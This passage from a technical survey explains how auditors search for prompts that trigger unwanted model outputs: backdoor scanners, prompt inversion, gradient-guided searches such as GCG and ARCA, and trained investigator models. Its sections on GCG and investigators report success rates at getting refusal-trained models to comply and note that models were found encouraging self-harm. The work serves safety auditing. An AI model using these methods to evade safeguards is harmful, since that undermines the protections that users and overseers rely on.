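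Bullwinkel and colleagues also built a scanner that doesn't require the unwanted output as a starting point. A backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner has the model generate text in 510 different ways and collects phrases that recur. It then inserts pieces of these phrases into ordinary prompts. A piece is suspicious if there is little attention between it and the rest of the prompt, and the model's reply is both unusually predictable and sharply different from the normal one. According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but it focuses on fixed triggers.

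A trigger defined by meaning may never appear in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was about Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. This test did not include the complete scanner.

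Qin, Hua and colleagues, in a 2025 progress report, started from a known reply and searched for triggers of this kind. They trained a model to say "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. They then took prompts without fruit and looked for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce the same reply. To interpret the change, they compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into parts that people can often label. The closest features were about fruit. In a blind test, one researcher used the same approach to work out that a colleague's model reacted to astrology combined with prophetic language.

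The approach failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found internal changes that made the model warn about bananas, but none of the closest features concerned peanuts. In an unmodified model, the search found changes that produced the target reply "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, but the method that had worked best on the fruit model found no feature related to Mars.

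### From a reply back to its prompt

Privacy researchers usually want to recover the exact prompt, and their chances depend on how much of the output they can see. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens computes 150,000 probabilities before it chooses the next token, but the chosen token alone carries at most about 17 bits of information.

Long prompts are hard to recover even from a model's full set of logits, the raw scores from which it calculates probabilities. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) introduces SODA, which searches for an input that reproduces those logits. In a test on longer inputs, SODA recovered 2,260 of 77,228 ordinary tokens, or 2.9%. A general gradient-guided search recovered 640, and a trained inverse model recovered 167. SODA also recovered some backdoor triggers from the logits they produced.

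Suhail and colleagues use only the text of a single reply. Their method, previous-token prediction, trains a new model to write backward:

1. Start the target model from each token in its vocabulary and let it write a sequence of 256 tokens.
2. Reverse each sequence and train the new model to predict the next token, which is the previous token of the original text.
3. Fine-tune the new model on 400 real prompts and the target model's replies to them, also reversed.
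4. Give it a reversed reply and let it continue, then reverse the continuation to get a prompt.

For a small Qwen model, running the first step once generates about 38 million tokens and takes roughly an hour on one GPU.

On 100 test prompts, previous-token prediction scored 64.8 for exact match, compared with 25.4 for Output-to-Prompt, an earlier method that also works from text. The exact-match score can't be the percentage of prompts recovered in full, because each of those prompts would score 100 for token overlap and the average overlap would be at least 64.8. It was 63.6. Output-to-Prompt did slightly better on two measures of similarity in meaning, so previous-token prediction seems to be better at recovering the wording but not the meaning.

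The backward model can also suggest several prompts for one reply, which is the more useful result for an auditor. Given a reply with advice about competitors' prices, it produced the original question and six others on related subjects. Suhail and colleagues also fed reconstructed prompts back into the target model and compared the new replies with the original ones. The average similarity in meaning was 88 out of 100.

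This is still weak evidence that the method would find rare failures, because every test reply came from the target model answering an ordinary prompt. If a reply almost never occurs, the backward model's training data may contain nothing like it, and the backward model may suggest a natural-looking question that the target model answers harmlessly.

### One-to-one inside the model

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that transformers almost always give different prompts different internal states. The internal state here is the list of numbers the model computes at the last token of the prompt, just before it predicts the next token. An injective, or one-to-one, function never gives two inputs the same result.

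The proof treats the distance between the states of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. The parts of a standard transformer are so smooth that this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing, for any two prompts, weights that give them different states. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same state, and the proof also shows that this remains true after training by gradient descent. Only a finite number of prompts fit into a model, so the result holds for all pairs at once. It doesn't cover ReLU networks, because the ReLU has a sharp corner.

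They also compared about five billion pairs of real prompts in each of several models and found no two prompts with the same state. Rounding can give different prompts the same state. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no such cases at full precision or when it rounded the internal activity to 8 bits, but found some at 4 bits.

An algorithm called SIPIT can recover a prompt's text exactly from the internal states at every position. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT tries first tokens until one produces the observed state, then does the same for the second token, and so on. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million trials, compared with 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. A gradient helps choose which tokens to try first. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts, in 28 seconds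 on average.

Different prompts can still produce the same text. A blog post also titled *Language models are injective and hence invertible* gives the example of prompts that end with "answer with yes or no". Each puts the model in a different state, but many lead to the same answer. The small models described earlier allow about 7 × 10⁴⁶ prompts of ten tokens, but have only 48,262 possible next tokens. If the model always chooses the most probable token, at least one token must be the answer to more than 10⁴² of those prompts.

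SIPIT can't help an auditor who has only an unwanted output, because it needs internal states that a real prompt has produced. The auditor could search for a state that leads to the output, as Qin and colleagues did. But there are only finitely many prompts and a continuum of states, so a state found this way is almost certainly not one that any prompt produces.

One reply can't identify its prompt, but the probabilities of all possible replies can, at least in theory. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the one-to-one result from internal states to these probabilities. They then tried to recover a hidden instruction from 10,000 replies. The instruction told a model to love a certain animal, but the replies contained only sequences of numbers. A good candidate prompt makes the replies probable, which gives a low loss:

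| Prompt | Loss on the replies | Runs that named the animal | Animal given as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| Gradient-guided search | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| SALVE, their method | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| The original instruction | 0.410 | – | 98% |

SALVE first optimises a list of numbers that takes the place of the prompt. It then asks the model to put the list into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the replies. The prompts found by the gradient-guided search explained the replies better than no prompt, but they were strings of unrelated words and barely changed which animal the model named as its favourite.

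## How does gradient-guided search find a prompt for a given output?

Gradient-guided search starts from an arbitrary prompt and swaps tokens until the target model gives the output the auditor has named. For a prompt x and an output y with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the search tries to maximise

log p(y|x) = log p(y₁|x) + log p(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the model always picks the most probable next token, any prompt with p(y|x) above 0.5 is certain to produce y. Since p(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, each of those probabilities must also exceed 0.5, so no other token can be more probable at any step. Jones and colleagues (2023) found that much lower values of p(y|x) are often enough in practice.

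Tokens are discrete, so a search can't change a token slightly, the way it can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter. But the model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and its calculations from there on are smooth. This means the gradient with respect to an embedding exists, though most of the points it leads to don't match any token. The usual solution is to rank the real tokens by the gradient and then run the model on the best few.

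### One swap worked through

Suppose a position in the prompt holds token v, with embedding e(v), and let g be the gradient of log p(y|x) at that embedding. Replacing v with token w changes the log probability by roughly

(e(w) − e(v)) · g

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This is a first-order estimate, which extends the slope at e(v) in a straight line to e(w).

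In a made-up example, the prompt is "a warm month brings" and the target word is "snow". Embeddings have only two entries, the embedding of "warm" is (1, 0), and g is (−2, 1). The log probability of "snow" starts at −5.0, a probability of 0.7%.

| Replacement for "warm" | Embedding | Estimated change | Estimated log probability | Exact log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | (−0.5, 0.5) | +3.5 | −1.5 | −3.2 |
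| winter | (0, 1) | +3.0 | −2.0 | −2.3 |
| dry | (0.5, −0.5) | +0.5 | −4.5 | Not checked |
| sunny | (1.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −5.5 | Not checked |

The estimate ranks "cold" first, but running the model on the top two shows that "winter" raises the probability of "snow" more, to 10%. The search keeps "winter" and tries another swap.

With GPT-2's vocabulary, checking every replacement for one prompt token would take 50,256 runs of the model. According to *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), ranking all the replacements by gradient takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass.

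The reduction in computation depends on the gradient accurately predicting the effect of switching to distant tokens, which *ADAPT* (2026) describes as the method's operative assumption. That assumption doesn't always hold. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), choosing replacements at random worked about as well as ranking them by gradient on one Qwen model, so the exact checks probably accounted for most of the search's success there.

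### From HotFlip to GCG

The swap estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to change letters in news stories so that a classifier chose the wrong topic. Changing one letter made the classifier label a story about Soweto's 100th birthday "Sci/Tech" instead of "World", with 95% confidence. Retraining the classifier on such examples reduced the search's success rate from 98% to 69%.

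Shin and colleagues applied the idea to language models to find out what the models had learned. They searched for a few tokens to add after a film review that would make the model fill in a blank with a word matching the reviewer's opinion. The best tokens for the model RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With them, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a sentence the researchers wrote themselves.

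Three more methods followed in 2023. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, which adjusts the embeddings freely but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens. Jones and colleagues published ARCA, which can change the output as well as the prompt. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), by Andy Zou and colleagues, keeps the output fixed. It compares swaps at many positions before making one, whereas ARCA chooses a position first. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) attributes GCG's large improvement over AutoPrompt to this comparison across positions. GCG has since become a standard test of models' safeguards.

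### How ARCA searches for prompt and output together

ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) was built for audits, where the auditor often knows what kind of output to look for but not its exact words. The auditor scores a prompt x and an output y with a function φ(x, y). In the earlier example, the score is high when the prompt is in French and the output is in English. ARCA searches for a high-scoring pair in which y is the model's own completion of x.

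That last condition has no useful gradient, because the completion jumps from one token to another. ARCA replaces it with a term that rewards probable completions, and maximises

φ(x, y) + λ log p(y|x)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Fill the prompt and the output with random tokens.
2. Choose one position and rank every token in the vocabulary by an approximate value of the objective.
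3. Compute the exact value for the 32 highest-ranked tokens and keep the best.
4. Move to the next position, going through the prompt and then the output. Stop when the model really does complete x with y and φ is high enough, or after 50 rounds.

ARCA's search is much easier because it can change the output directly, as well as the prompt. It can put an English word into the output and then look for prompt tokens that make that word more probable. If it could change only the prompt, it would have to find one that happened to produce English.

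Ranking output tokens requires some care. Suppose the current output is "in the city" and ARCA is choosing a replacement for "the". The replacement affects log p(y|x) in two ways:

- It has its own probability after the prompt and "in". One run of the model gives this exactly for every token in the vocabulary.
- It changes the probability of "city". ARCA estimates this effect from gradients.

The gradient alone does not capture the first effect. The model uses a token as input only when predicting later ones, so the gradient at "the" reflects how likely "city" is to follow but not how likely "the" is after "in". At "city", the last token, the gradient of log p(y|x) is zero, so AutoPrompt has no information about which final words the model is likely to produce.

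ARCA also averages the gradients at 32 randomly chosen tokens, instead of using only the gradient at the current token. Jones and colleagues suggest that this makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate for distant tokens. But averaging can hide useful information. In the two-region network, the slopes at 5 and −5 are 1 and −1, so their average is 0, even though moving in either direction makes a difference.

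For a fixed output and a three-token prompt, ARCA makes at most 4,800 exact checks (50 rounds × 3 positions × 32 candidates). There are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

### Tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J

Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on GPT-2, with 762 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. In one test, the required output was the name of a US senator, and the prompt could not share any tokens with it. Without that rule, the search could simply have put the name in the prompt. They repeated the test with prompts limited to lowercase letters, because many of the other prompts were just lists of capitalised words. The table shows how often each method found a working prompt, averaged over prompt lengths from two to eight tokens:

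| Model and permitted tokens | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, any | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2, lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J, any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J, lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

The output never changes in this test, so ARCA's advantage here comes from averaging the gradients.

Some of the prompts revealed real errors. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who no longer held that office.

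Longer outputs were harder to find prompts for. Jones and colleagues collected 592 three-token comments that people had rated as toxic, and every method failed on most of them. For the comments where at least one run of any method found a prompt, the success rates on GPT-2 were 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for an older method called GBDA. These rates exclude the remaining comments, which may have no working prompt or may have one that every method missed.

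The test of the joint search used 200 random starts for each prompt length. ARCA found some French and German prompts that GPT-2 completed in English, while AutoPrompt found none. GPT-2 completed one prompt, "estchef tenant", with "in the city". This shows the model switching languages, although the prompt isn't grammatical French.

### Are larger models harder to search?

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are harder to attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used GCG to make language models misclassify text. On film reviews, it succeeded almost every time against a Pythia model with 7.6 million parameters, but less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task comparing word lengths, size made no clear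 difference.

Howe and colleagues tested chat models on requests the models had been trained to refuse, and found that larger models were consistently harder to search. They attribute this to safety training, because larger models seem to learn more from each example of it. They also found that the success rate rises smoothly with more computation. So a low success rate may only mean that the search stopped early.

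Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, also tested GCG on requests that models should refuse. They scored the replies in two ways, by checking for standard refusal phrases and by asking GPT-4o whether the content was harmful:

| Target model | Success by phrase check | Success according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.3% | 62.6% |
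| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | Not usable | 4.0% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that success falls with model size, but the three models come from different developers and were trained differently, so size may not be the cause. The searches were also fairly short, at 200 steps each.

A model's vocabulary size may affect how often the original prompt can be recovered more than its number of parameters does. In *GPT, But Backwards*, SODA recovered 94% of random five-token prompts from the logits of an 85-million-parameter GPT-2, and 92% from a version with 1.5 billion parameters. For a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and a vocabulary three times as large, it recovered only 67%.

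### Prompts that nobody would type

These searches typically return gibberish, like AutoPrompt's best film-review prompt, because the objective rewards any prompt that makes the output probable and most token sequences are not normal language. In their paper on investigator agents, Li and colleagues note that such prompts are easy to detect and defend against. A gibberish prompt can still be a real failure, as an unrecognisable image can, but it reveals little about ordinary use.

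The main way to make the prompts more natural is to reward fluency. Jones and colleagues add a term to the search objective, with an adjustable weight, for the average log probability of each prompt token given the tokens before it. They also sometimes fix the prompt's opening words, such as "She said". A better target model helps too. The prompts found for GPT-J were more natural than those for GPT-2, even without a fluency term.

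This term acts like the prior in model inversion. But it is an average over tokens, and its weight is picked by hand. The best-scoring prompt therefore isn't necessarily the most probable one given the output, and changing the weight can change which prompt scores best.

Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), an extension of GCG, tries a range of weights on fluency. According to *ContextBench* (2025), the resulting prompts show how much effectiveness the auditor must give up for fluency. A high fluency score can be misleading, though, because a repetitive prompt is also very predictable.

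### When the target string stands in for a behaviour

An exact string is easy to score but may represent the behaviour badly. Suppose an auditor wants to know when a model forecasts rain, and chooses "It will rain tomorrow" as the target. A prompt that produces "Expect showers tomorrow" counts as a failure even though the model has forecast rain, while one that produces "It will rain tomorrow is a sentence with four words" counts as a success, although that output isn't a forecast.

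The same problem affects tests of safeguards, where the target is often only the opening of a reply. The model may produce that opening and then write something harmless. The phrase check used by Tan and colleagues is also loose, since a meaningless reply passes if it contains no refusal. On the Qwen model, about 31% of all attempts passed this check but produced replies that GPT-4o did not rate as harmful, assuming that every reply GPT-4o did rate as harmful also passed.

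ARCA's objective φ can score an output's meaning instead of requiring particular words. But a strong search may exploit the scoring model's mistakes. When Jones and colleagues used a neural network to score toxicity, ARCA found non-toxic text that the network scored as toxic. They replaced the network with a simpler score that rates each token separately and adds up the ratings. This score was harder to exploit, but it can't recognise a sentence that is offensive only as a whole.

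### Local optima and false successes

A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck. Suppose the target word is "mustard" and the prompt contains "ice cream". Changing "ice cream" to "hot dog" would make "mustard" more probable, but the search has to go through "hot cream" or "ice dog" first. If both make "mustard" less probable, the search will keep "ice cream".

The usual remedy is to restart from other random prompts, and another is to occasionally accept a worse prompt. When Tan and colleagues tried the second remedy on the Llama model, the success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6% as measured by the phrase check, but did not clearly improve as judged by GPT-4o.

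Some prompts that work during the search fail when the auditor tests them again. A team in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, ran its search with rounded numbers to save time. A small fraction of its prompts failed when the team ran them in batches, so it retested every prompt and discarded those that no longer worked.

A prompt that succeeds in the search can also fail most of the time in actual use. Suppose each token of a three-token output has a probability of 40%, and no alternative is more probable. A model that always picks the most probable token will produce the output every time, but a chatbot that samples its tokens will produce it only 6.4% of the time. The auditor should therefore also measure the elicitation probability under the chatbot's actual settings.

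### Searching without the weights

Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often don't have. They can instead search a smaller open model and try the resulting prompts on the target. Jones and colleagues did this with 100 prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic text. GPT-3 gave the same first token for half of them and a toxic reply for 20%. This method would still miss failures that only the larger model has.

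A search can also swap tokens without using gradients. Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple evolutionary algorithms, which mutate prompts and keep the best, could find prompts for most targets in the Trojan Detection Challenge.

### What do many restarts yield?

Restarting a search many times gives a list of working prompts, but the list doesn't show how many are missing. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, for example, the organisers trained 1,000 triggers into a model, ten for each of 100 target strings. They revealed the triggers for 20 of the strings, and competitors had to find the triggers for the other 80.

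The winning team used a modified version of GCG and scored 0.987 out of 1 for making the model produce the target strings, but only 0.167 for matching the triggers the organisers had planted. Both scores measure overlap between texts. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for matching the planted ones, so the team found many working prompts but recovered almost nothing of the planted triggers.

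More restarts would probably not have solved this. Maloyan and colleagues tried several objectives, but the planted triggers were often not even local optima, meaning that the search could find nearby prompts that scored better. Maloyan later conjectured in a thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but measured it on only one model, with 1.4 billion parameters.

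The challenge also shows that finding a prompt depends heavily on the search used. GCG's published code scored 0.068 for producing the target strings, compared with 0.987 for the winning version. Someone who had run only the published code might have concluded that most of the strings had no working prompt.

Researchers can estimate how often a search misses by testing it on prompts they already know. *GPT, But Backwards* reports that SODA finds 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps when it has the full logits. It concludes that a failed search of this kind gives 90% confidence that no four-token prompt produced the output. That doesn't follow, because the confidence also depends on how likely such a prompt was before the search. A failed search lowers a 50% chance to 9%, but lowers a 99% chance only to 91%.

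The 90% figure also doesn't apply to an audit that starts from text alone. With 25 tokens of output text and no logits, SODA recovered 3.6% of random prompts of up to ten tokens, GCG 1.7% and ARCA 1.6%. A search like this is therefore unlikely to find a particular prompt, though an auditor may be satisfied with a different one that works.

The number of times a search finds a failure also doesn't measure how common that failure is in use. In the two-region network, a gradient search from a random point in the domain reaches the right-hand and left-hand regions 45% of the time each, and gets stuck in the flat middle the other 10%. If the inputs in use have a mean of 2 instead of 0, with the same standard deviation of 2, failures on the right are about 1,800 times as common as failures on the left. The search still finds both equally often.

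## How can prompts be sampled given the output they should produce?

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt x, given that the target model produced the output y, is

p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x) / p(y)

The prior p(x) is the probability that someone enters prompt x, and p(y|x) is the probability that the model then gives output y. Since p(y) is the same for every prompt, the posterior over prompts, p(x|y), is proportional to p(x) p(y|x). An auditor who samples from this posterior gets failing prompts in proportion to how often they cause the output when people use the model. Repeated gradient-guided searches instead find prompts in proportion to how easily the search reaches them.

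### A sample or the best prompt?

In a made-up example, the output set contains every reply with the phrase "over the lazy dog", and only three prompts ever lead to it:

| Prompt | Uses per million prompts | Chance of the phrase | Resulting phrases per million prompts | Share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" | 1 | 98% | 0.98 | 13% |
| "The quick brown fox jumps" | 2 | 70% | 1.40 | 19% |
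| "Give me a sentence to practise typing" | 50 | 10% | 5.00 | 68% |

A search that maximises p(y|x) returns the request to repeat the phrase, while one that maximises p(x|y) returns the request for typing practice. Either way, the auditor sees only one prompt. A sample of 100 prompts from the posterior would almost certainly contain all three, and it would show that users mostly get the phrase by asking for typing practice.

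The most probable prompt can also be unusual. Suppose users ask for typing practice in a thousand wordings, each used once in 20 million prompts. Each wording is then far less probable than the request to repeat the phrase, but together they make up 68% of the posterior.

A posterior sample can contain prompts that don't reliably produce the unwanted output, because a common prompt that rarely produces it may account for more cases than a rare prompt that always does. The request for typing practice, for example, produces the phrase only one time in ten. An auditor who needs a reproducible example has to run each sampled prompt several times and keep the reliable ones.

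### The prior decides which failures appear

In the two-region network, moving the centre of the prior from 0 to 2 makes negative failures so rare that a posterior sample of 100 would probably contain none, although the failure regions haven't changed.

Leaving out the prior amounts to treating all token sequences as equally likely. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) say in *BayesPrompt* that this is why gradient-guided searches tend to return meaningless prompts.

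An auditor concerned about ordinary users could estimate the prior from real conversations, while one concerned about deliberate misuse might prefer prompts written by attackers. In their paper on investigator agents, Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of data matters by training one prompt-writing model on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that may include attempts to get past safeguards, and another on UltraChat, a synthetic collection. They then trained both against the same target model, and each found working prompts for all 50 test requests that the target should have refused. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which neither had been trained against, the WildChat model's prompts worked for 26% of the requests and the UltraChat model's for none.

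### Training an investigator

An investigator is a language model that reads an output and writes a prompt intended to produce it. Training one is a form of amortised search, because the heavy computation happens only once. The trained investigator can then propose prompts for a new output in seconds, whereas a gradient-guided search starts again for each output.

Let q(x|y) be the probability that the investigator proposes prompt x for output y. Li and colleagues train it to maximise the average of

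log p(y|x) − β₁ log q(x|y) + β₂ log p(x)

over many outputs and the prompts it proposes for them. The log p(y|x) term rewards prompts that produce the output. The average of −log q(x|y) is the entropy of the proposals, which is high when the investigator spreads them over many different prompts, so the β₁ term rewards diversity. The β₂ term rewards fluency, with the target model's own probability for the prompt text as p(x). That probability measures how predictable the text is, which isn't necessarily how often users type it.

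When both weights are 1, the objective is equivalent to posterior inference. Because p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), the three terms combine into

log p(y) − log [q(x|y) / p(x|y)]

The investigator can't change log p(y). The average of the other logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the proposals and the posterior, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. So the best possible investigator samples exactly from the posterior.

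With other weights, the best investigator samples prompts in proportion to

[p(y|x) p(x)^β₂]^(1/β₁)

Li and colleagues used β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1 in their main test on web text. With these weights, a prompt that is a million times less common loses only a factor of ten. In the example above, the request to repeat the phrase would rise from 13% of the sample to 59%, and the request for typing practice would fall from 68% to 3%. The published investigators therefore favour reliable prompts over common ones, so their proposals don't show which prompts cause an output most often in actual use.

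Training has four steps:

1. Run the target model on prompts from a dataset, swap each prompt with its reply, and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the reply.
2. Have the investigator propose several prompts for each output. Compare them in pairs, and train it to prefer the prompt with the higher p(y|x).
3. Repeat the second step with a penalty on prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would propose.
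4. Draw the final prompts from a mixture of the investigators from all rounds.

With unlimited data, the investigator could learn the posterior from the swapped pairs alone, because each prompt appears with a given reply as often as Bayes' rule predicts, with the dataset as the prior. But rare outputs hardly ever appear in the pairs. After training on a million pairs of web text, the investigator usually wrote prompts on the right subject, such as education for a passage about teaching strategies, but those prompts often failed to produce the target text.

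The second step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let r(x) be the logarithm of the investigator's new probability of proposing x divided by its old one. DPO maximises

log σ(β[r(winner) − r(loser)]), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

This makes the better prompt of each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The gain levels off as the gap between the two grows, and a larger β keeps the investigator closer to its previous version.

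### Collapse onto "repeat after me"

DPO often led to mode collapse, in which nearly all the proposed prompts are of one kind. For the target phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic", the investigator generated instructions to repeat the phrase. Transformers are prone to repeating text, so this works for almost any output, and an investigator can score well without learning any other strategy. Such prompts show an auditor only that the model can repeat text in its prompt.

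The penalty in the third step makes repetition less rewarding. In each new round, the reward for a prompt is

log p(y|x) − λ log q_prev(x|y)

where q_prev is the average of the earlier investigators and λ = β₁ − β₂, which is 0.5 with the weights above. Suppose the earlier investigators propose a certain new prompt 10,000 times less often than a repetition prompt. The new prompt then earns the same reward even if it is 100 times less likely to produce the output. Li and colleagues show that this procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimisation method, applied to their objective.

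In a later round, the investigator proposed "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our", which leads naturally into the target phrase. On web text, one round produced prompts that list facts as in a table, and another produced passages that the target text continues.

The web-text test used 4,096 target passages. The scores below are based on log p(y|x), so values closer to zero are better:

| Investigator | Average score | Average of the best scores | Entropy |
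|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped pairs only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO without penalty) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| Rounds 1–4 combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO improved the scores but cut the entropy by more than half. The penalty in round 2 had the opposite effect, producing the most diverse prompts and the worst scores, and later rounds recovered most of the drop in scores. A single prompt from the combined investigators does worse on average than one from round 1. But if the auditor draws several prompts for each passage and keeps the best, the combined investigators do better, probably because different passages need different strategies.

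The combined entropy in the table is the simple average of the four rounds' entropies. A mixture has higher entropy than the average of its parts whenever the parts differ, so the figure probably understates the diversity of the combined investigators.

Further gains were small after about four rounds of training with the penalty, and too many repetitions of DPO could make the investigator write gibberish.

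### Misconceptions and personality traits

For outputs that a judge model scores against a rubric, Li and colleagues trained two investigators. The first writes a reply that fits the rubric, and the second finds a prompt to produce that reply. In an early test, this two-stage method did slightly better than the original prompts, while training a single investigator directly on the judge's score gave no improvement over the swapped pairs.

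They tried to make Llama-3.1 8B support 3,600 false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red makes bulls angry. They also tried to elicit 3,804 aberrant behaviours taken from DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. An attempt counted as a success if at least one of 25 prompts worked:

| Investigator | Misconceptions | Aberrant behaviours |
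|---|---|---|
| Swapped pairs only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| Round 1 (DPO without penalty) | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| Round 2 | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| Round 3 | 84.4% | 80.9% |
| Rounds 1–3 combined | 85.2% | 80.7% |

If every prompt had the same chance of working, a 7.4% chance per prompt would be enough to reach 85% with 25 prompts. The 85% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model gives false answers 85% of the time.

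Most of the success came from the swapped pairs, and the penalty added very little. Pooling the prompts from all three rounds raised the success rate for misconceptions to 93%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that different strategies suit different targets. But the pool contained 75 prompts per target instead of 25, and extra attempts would raise the rate even without new strategies.

Some of the successes are also less worrying than they sound. One prompt was written in the voice of someone who had just been bitten by a vampire, and when the model played along, this counted as supporting the belief that vampire bites turn people into vampires. Another asked the model to rewrite a text from the perspective of someone who struggles to throw things away, so the model showed the trait on request.

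Li and colleagues warn that an investigator can learn to satisfy the judge without producing the intended behaviour, and saw some cases of this in their results. They suggest giving the judge tools or outside databases. They expect fewer problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than producing it.

### Unwanted behaviour from ordinary prompts

Transluce, a non-profit lab that employs several of the researchers behind the investigator paper, has since looked for prompts that an ordinary user might write. A rare behaviour is hard to train on because almost every reply scores zero, so the scores don't distinguish a prompt that triggers the behaviour once in a million replies from one that triggers it once in a billion.

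In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann describes a smoother reward. A separate proposal model writes replies that show the behaviour, and the target model's probabilities for those replies indicate which prompt makes them more likely. The reward, called the propensity bound or PRBO, is a lower bound on how strongly the target model tends towards the behaviour. According to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, investigators trained with it found previously unknown behaviours in versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. In some cases, a model encouraged self-harm in reply to an ordinary-seeming prompt.

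*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) is a larger collection, listing more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, each triggered by a single user prompt. For instance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked a question in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. The researchers found the patterns by gradually changing prompts towards a behaviour with access to the model's internals, and by generating and testing large numbers of prompts without that access.

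The searches often exploited gaps in the rubrics. An early judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as a harmful recommendation. People therefore reviewed and labelled the cases the searches found, and a language model revised the rubric until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the human labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues then sampled many more replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurs, and got rates from 1% of replies to nearly all of them. These are rates among replies to such prompts, and don't measure how many users will enter one. Schwettmann makes the same point about the prompts that investigators find, and says that Transluce is building simulated users to help estimate how likely such situations are.

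### Reverse models and random edits

Several other methods sample from a posterior over text. A reverse language model, like the one Suhail and colleagues trained, samples the last token of the prompt given the output, then the second-to-last token given the output and the last token, and so on. If the model's conditional probabilities are all correct, the finished prompt is an exact sample from the posterior.

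*LEDOM* (2025) describes a general model of this kind, which takes questions, reasoning steps and answers in reversed token order. Such a model learns what usually comes before a text rather than what makes a particular model produce it. Suhail and colleagues avoid this problem by training on text that the target model generated. But that text starts from each token in the vocabulary in turn, so the implied prior is very different from what users type. Their fine-tuning on real prompts may only partly correct this.

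Nando Tezoh and colleagues use a reverse model only to write a starting prompt, then improve it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. At each step, the algorithm replaces, inserts or deletes a token or two. It accepts the change from x to x′ with probability

min(1, [p(x′) p(y|x′) Q(x|x′)] / [p(x) p(y|x) Q(x′|x)])

where Q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing that change. The unknown p(y) cancels out. In the typing example, if Q is the same in both directions, the algorithm always accepts a move from the request to repeat the phrase (0.98) to the request for typing practice (5.00). It accepts the opposite move about 20% of the time. In the long run, it therefore visits the two prompts in the proportion 0.98 to 5.00, as the posterior requires.

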